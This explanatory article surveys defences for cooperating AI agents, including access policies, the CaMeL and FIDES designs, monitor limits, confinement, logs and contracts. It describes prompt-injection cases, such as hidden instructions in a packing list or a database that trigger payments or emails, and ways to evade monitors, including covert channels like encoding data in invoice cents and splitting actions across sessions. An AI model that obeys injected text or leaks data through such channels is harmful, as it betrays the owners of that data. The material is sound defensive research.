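An instruction in A's prompt, such as "always ask before sending customer data", is not an enforcement point. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that the model can ignore such an instruction or injected text can override it. A request that the gateway refuses never reaches B, whatever the model writes.

### Cedar and task-based access control

The gateway needs a policy that a program can apply. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a language for such policies that Amazon Web Services uses at scale. In Cedar, `principal` means whoever makes the request, here agent A rather than the firm. Two rules for the shipment might look like this:

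```
permit(
  principal == Agent::"A",
  action == Action::"send",
  resource
) when { resource.shipment == "S-104" };

forbid(
  principal,
  action == Action::"send",
  resource
) when { resource.kind == "customer-list" };
```

The `permit` rule lets A send any document that belongs to this shipment. The `forbid` rule stops every agent from sending a customer list. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` always overrides a `permit`, so a carelessly added `permit` can't expose the list.

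Cutler and colleagues used the proof language Lean to prove properties like these about a model of Cedar. The engine that applications use is a separate program in Rust, which they compare with the model on many random inputs. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) counts the engine as part of the trusted base of any application that relies on it. Building the model and its proofs exposed four bugs in the tool that checks policies for mistakes.

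Cedar can also translate a set of policies into a logical formula and have a solver look for a request that breaks some rule. In tests this took an average of 75.1 milliseconds. Before changing its policies, A's provider could prove that no request to send a customer list would get through. But the proof relies on documents being labelled correctly. If somebody pastes the list into a file labelled "packing list", Cedar correctly applies both rules and lets A send it.

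AGNTCY's task-based access control applies similar rules to tool names. An administrator might allow `tariff_lookup`, deny `delete_customer` and require approval for `pay_duty`. When an agent calls `pay_duty`, the service notifies a registered device, showing which agent is calling which tool, and waits a short time for a person to answer. The service checks the rules at every call, so a rule change can take effect on the next call without waiting for a token to expire.

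The name is slightly misleading, because the current rules give an agent standing permissions that don't depend on its task. The rules also work only on requests that include a tool name. A2A requests don't include one, so in AGNTCY's own example of two agents working together, no rules are enforced on the requests between them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A rule that allows B to call `pay_duty` can't tell whether the firm's request or the packing list prompted the call. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, was designed to make that difference matter. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it uses two language models. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. A quarantined model reads untrusted documents but can't call tools. For B's job,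 the program might be:

```python
goods = quarantined_model("Describe the goods and give their value", packing_list)
rate = tariff_rate(goods.description)
pay(payee="customs office", amount=goods.value * rate)
```

The planning model writes the program without seeing the packing list, so hidden text in the list can't add a payment for a "port release fee". Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. CaMeL also records where each value came from, so a policy can block a tool call whose arguments have the wrong origin.

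The packing list can still affect the numbers. If hidden text causes the quarantined model to report a value of 35,000 euros instead of 3,500, B orders a payment of 1,400 euros instead of 140. The bank would refuse the payment because C's token has a 150-euro limit. CaMeL protects the choice of action and the token limits the damage from a bad number, so the firm benefits from having both.

Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let the planning model choose one step at a time, but attach labels to all the data it uses. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. If $R(x)$ is the set of permitted readers of $x$, then anything made from both $x$ and $y$ has the readers

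$$R(x) \cap R(y)$$

Suppose the firm, A and B may read the packing list, but only the firm and A may read the customer list. Only the firm and A may then read a summary of both lists, so FIDES would stop A from sending it to B. FIDES also blocks a consequential action, such as a payment, if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it.

On its own, that rule would block most useful work, because one untrusted email would taint everything the model did afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables that the planning model can pass along without reading. If the planning model needs a fact from a variable, an isolated model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves very little room for an injected instruction.

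### The price in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks with injected instructions. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. The protection also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
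|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the failures were by design. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. Other failures were mistakes by the model, and using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%.

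CaMeL has done worse on ordinary tasks in other researchers' tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports a completion rate of about 30%. Both papers present competing systems and so may be biased against CaMeL, but their figures agree closely.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies enabled. It explains that some tasks are impossible under such rules because they require somebody to endorse untrusted data, meaning to declare it fit to act on. B's whole job requires this endorsement, because the duty depends on what the exporter wrote.

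These systems also use more computation. CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). With small models, *CapLite* (2026) measured a ratio of about 3.3, and 20 of 13,935 attacks got through. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reported model fees of \$5.40 for CaMeL and \$76.07 for FIDES on 17 tasks that involved operating a computer. These fees are trivial next to a shipment's budget, so the lost tasks matter more.

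That loss in task success seems to be shrinking. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

### When a protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their original plans, but the coordinating agent's message to the notification agent included the summary, which contained the hidden instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and planned an extra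 email to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that if a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, and users can ask the agents to pass results along, then some request will let untrusted text shape another agent's plan.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each handover one channel for instructions and another for data. The sender's software blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel. Across five models, each tested with 949 attacks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL.

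A2A can carry text and structured data as separate parts of a message, so A and B could adopt something similar. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all the agents themselves. In the shipment, B would have to trust that A's instructions contain nothing from the packing list, or ask for an attestation that A runs the right software.

### What a monitor can enforce

FIDES controls the copying of data into messages, a property known as explicit secrecy, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't control what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose B asks a carrier for a quote to Graz only because the customer list shows a big buyer there. The request contains no text from the list but still reveals something about the list. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reports that in tests FIDES missed 23 of 40 such indirect flows and wrongly flagged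 94 of 140 harmless cases.

A better monitor can't completely close this gap. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised exactly which policies a program can enforce by watching another program run. He assumed a monitor that sees what has happened so far, doesn't know what the program might do next, and can only stop it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which rule out some bad event. If $P$ is the set of permitted runs and $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$, then for a safety property

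$$\sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

Every bad run reaches a point after which no continuation $\tau$ can make it acceptable. To see why, suppose the monitor stops a run after step $i$. It would also stop every other run that starts with the same $i$ steps, because it can't tell them apart. If it never stops a permitted run, all of those runs must be bad.

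"Payments total at most 2,000 euros" is a safety property, because once the total passes 2,000, no later payment can undo the violation. Basin et al. (2012) note that rules about past actions can also be safety properties, so a monitor can enforce "send nothing outside after reading the customer list". "C eventually pays the duty" is not a safety property, because C could still pay later. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes later work on stronger monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, and a bank with that power could pay the duty itself.

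Secrecy is harder because it isn't a property of one run. A system has non-interference if outsiders see the same outputs as they would if the secret inputs were absent, as *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines it. Checking this means comparing what happened with what would have happened. Suppose B also publishes a discount every year:

| | Biggest buyer is in Graz | Biggest buyer is in Linz |
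|---|---|---|
| B keeps the secret | Discount in March | Discount in March |
| B leaks the secret | Discount in March | Discount in April |

If the biggest buyer really is in Graz, both versions of B offer a discount in March. The runs look the same to a monitor, so it can't allow one version and stop the other.

A monitor can still guarantee secrecy by enforcing a stricter rule, such as forbidding B to send anything to outsiders after reading the list. Costa and colleagues rejected a rule of this kind as too restrictive, and it would stop B from filing the declaration. Another method, secure multi-execution, runs the program more than once and replaces secret inputs with default values in runs at a lower security level, according to *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021). B would run once with the real list and once with a dummy, and outsiders would see only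 the output of the dummy run. This requires control of the computer B runs on, which A doesn't have.

### The confinement problem

Suppose A did have that control, because B's provider agreed to let its agent run on A's servers. Butler Lampson considered a similar case in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which a customer uses a service that somebody else wrote and wants to stop it from passing the customer's data to the service's owner.

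Blocking B's network access would stop it from sending the list home directly. But Shmatikov's course slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, also list covert channels, which carry information through things not intended for communication, such as the load on a shared machine or, in a timing channel, when something happens. B's provider still has to learn some things, including how much to charge. If B's invoices range from 60.00 to 60.99 euros, the cents can encode any number from 0 to 99. B can then send a four-digit Austrian postcode, such as the biggest buyer's, in two invoices.

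A can close this channel by paying a fixed fee, and it can hide B's response times by delivering every answer after the same delay. Other channels may remain, and each measure makes the service slower or less convenient. If B calls another agent, C, then A has to confine C too unless it trusts C, because B could pass the list to C and let C leak it. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that the usual techniques of listing covert channels and reducing their capacity may not be enough against agents that act strategically.

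### After the list has left

In most deals B's provider runs its agent on its own servers, so A can't confine that agent. A's gateway can refuse to send a document and can reject anything B sends back. But once B has the customer list, it can save a copy, use it for another client or sell it, and none of this passes through A's gateway. Even if the list arrived with FIDES labels, only B's software could enforce them.

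Kroehl makes a related distinction. Any company can restrict its own agent on its own authority, whereas rules for a whole network need other companies to accept them. The firm has four main ways to reduce its dependence on B's good conduct:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What the firm still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Send less data | Leaks of anything B never receives | B, with the data it does receive |
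| Run B's code on A's side | Most copying, but not covert channels | A's provider and its isolation software |
| Send data only to attested hardware | Copying by B's staff or by unapproved programs | The hardware, and whoever approved the program |
| Use a shared gateway | Forbidden messages that pass through the gateway | The gateway's operator |

Sending less data takes the least effort and requires no assumptions about B. A customs declaration needs only one buyer's address, so A can send that address and keep the rest of the list. But if the firm has 80 buyers and ships to a different 20 each month, B will have the whole list after four months. The firm could divide its shipments among several brokers, though each would then have less experience with its goods.

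Running B's code on A's side protects the firm's secrets but exposes the provider's, because A would then hold the model's weights. The provider would also have to support its software on machines it doesn't manage.

Attested hardware could protect both sides, since A would send the list only to a program that an auditor had approved, without seeing the program. The approved program must delete the list afterwards and restrict where its outputs go. If it contains a language model with free access to email, it can leak the list even when the hardware works as intended. B's provider may also own the machine, which would make it easier to carry out the physical attacks described earlier.

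A shared gateway could apply the same policy to A, B and C, as SAGA's registry does for contact between agents. Kroehl objects that such a design requires a trusted party, which competing companies lack. The gateway would also handle a lot of business traffic and become an attractive target. It still wouldn't detect B copying the list from one of its own disks to another.

### Receipts, logs and revocation

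If the firm can't prevent misuse, it can still collect evidence for a later dispute. When A sends a document, B can sign a receipt containing the document's hash and the time. MolTrust goes slightly further by having both parties sign each interaction record. If B later denies that A mentioned the lithium batteries, A can produce B's signed receipt for the packing list that includes them. The receipt doesn't show what B did with the document.

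A tamper-evident log makes it harder to rewrite history. Each entry $e_i$ goes into a hash that also covers the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i)$$

If B's provider changes entry 40, then $h_{40}$ and every later hash no longer match. Muruaga notes that this check doesn't reveal the removal of the last few entries, because what remains is a shorter valid chain. A provider that holds the only copy could also change an entry and recompute every hash from entry 40 onward. The remedy for both is to regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company, or to keep the log in storage that only accepts additions.

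The hashes don't show that the log is complete. Muruaga's gateway addresses this by committing a record to the log before each action and refusing to act if it can't reach the log. The log therefore has an entry for every action that goes through the gateway, but not for actions that bypass it.

Revocation stops B from fetching more data. MolTrust's permission documents include an address where others can check whether a permission is still valid, and its system refuses the action if it can't reach that address. This is the safer choice, but a registry failure can block legitimate work. A signed, timestamped revocation can also prove that B's permission ended at 10:05 and that any later use was unauthorised, but it doesn't erase the copy B made at 10:02.

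### Authorised steps with a harmful result

Even a complete and honest log may not show that anything went wrong. Suppose an investigator manages to join the records of everyone involved and finds this:

| Time | What B did | Why it was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Read the firm's customer list | A's permission for the shipment |
| 10:40 | Saved a "regional market summary" | B's provider owns the storage |
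| 11:15 | Sent the summary to a subscriber | The subscriber's contract |

Every step was authorised, and the harm comes from combining them. The investigator would have to read the summary, and perhaps know the firm's customers, to recognise the harm.

Muruaga's system checks each action against what the agent has already done in the same session. An administrator lists forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message. The system can also forbid longer sequences, which catches an agent that saves the data somewhere else before sending it. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome if the gateway handles requests one at a time and the list includes, for each forbidden outcome, at least one pair of actions that outcome requires.

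The completeness of the list matters a great deal. In one test, a complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. In another test, which assumed that the attacker controlled the model, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. Under these rules, the task completion rate of ordinary agents fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points without such approvals.

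An agent can evade the check by reading the list in one session and sending the summary in another, because the system starts a new history for each session. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation. Between providers, the histories are always separate. A's gateway records that B received the list, and B's gateway records that B sent a summary to a subscriber, but neither has both records unless the companies share them. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such accumulation among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

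### Who answers for the damage

Lampson noted in 1973 that a customer who receives wrong results from a service can use them to claim compensation, but a service that leaks confidential data will generally leave no sign of it. For the firm, a faulty customs declaration is therefore a fairly ordinary commercial dispute, while a leaked customer list may never lead to one.

The firm can improve its chances by putting a fake customer in the copy it gives B, with an address that appears in no other copy. If a competitor later writes to that address, B's copy is the likely source. This is much stronger evidence than B's signature on a receipt. It won't catch B if B sells a summary without names.

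Public rules are beginning to require better records. Kroehl reports that Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, requires each agent to have a verifiable identity and an audit trail showing whose authority it acted under. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses, and Kroehl places that duty on the company relying on a trust protocol, not on the protocol. These requirements would help the firm identify who was involved, but they don't determine who pays for a leaked customer list.

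Enforcement therefore depends largely on contracts. A's provider could require B's provider to delete the list after the job, allow audits, obtain consent before hiring C, and accept responsibility for whatever C does. Since the loss from a leak is hard to measure, the contract could also set a fixed sum for each proven breach. If the firm has a contract only with A's provider, that contract needs similar terms. Otherwise, A's provider could recover money from B's provider without owing any of it to the firm.
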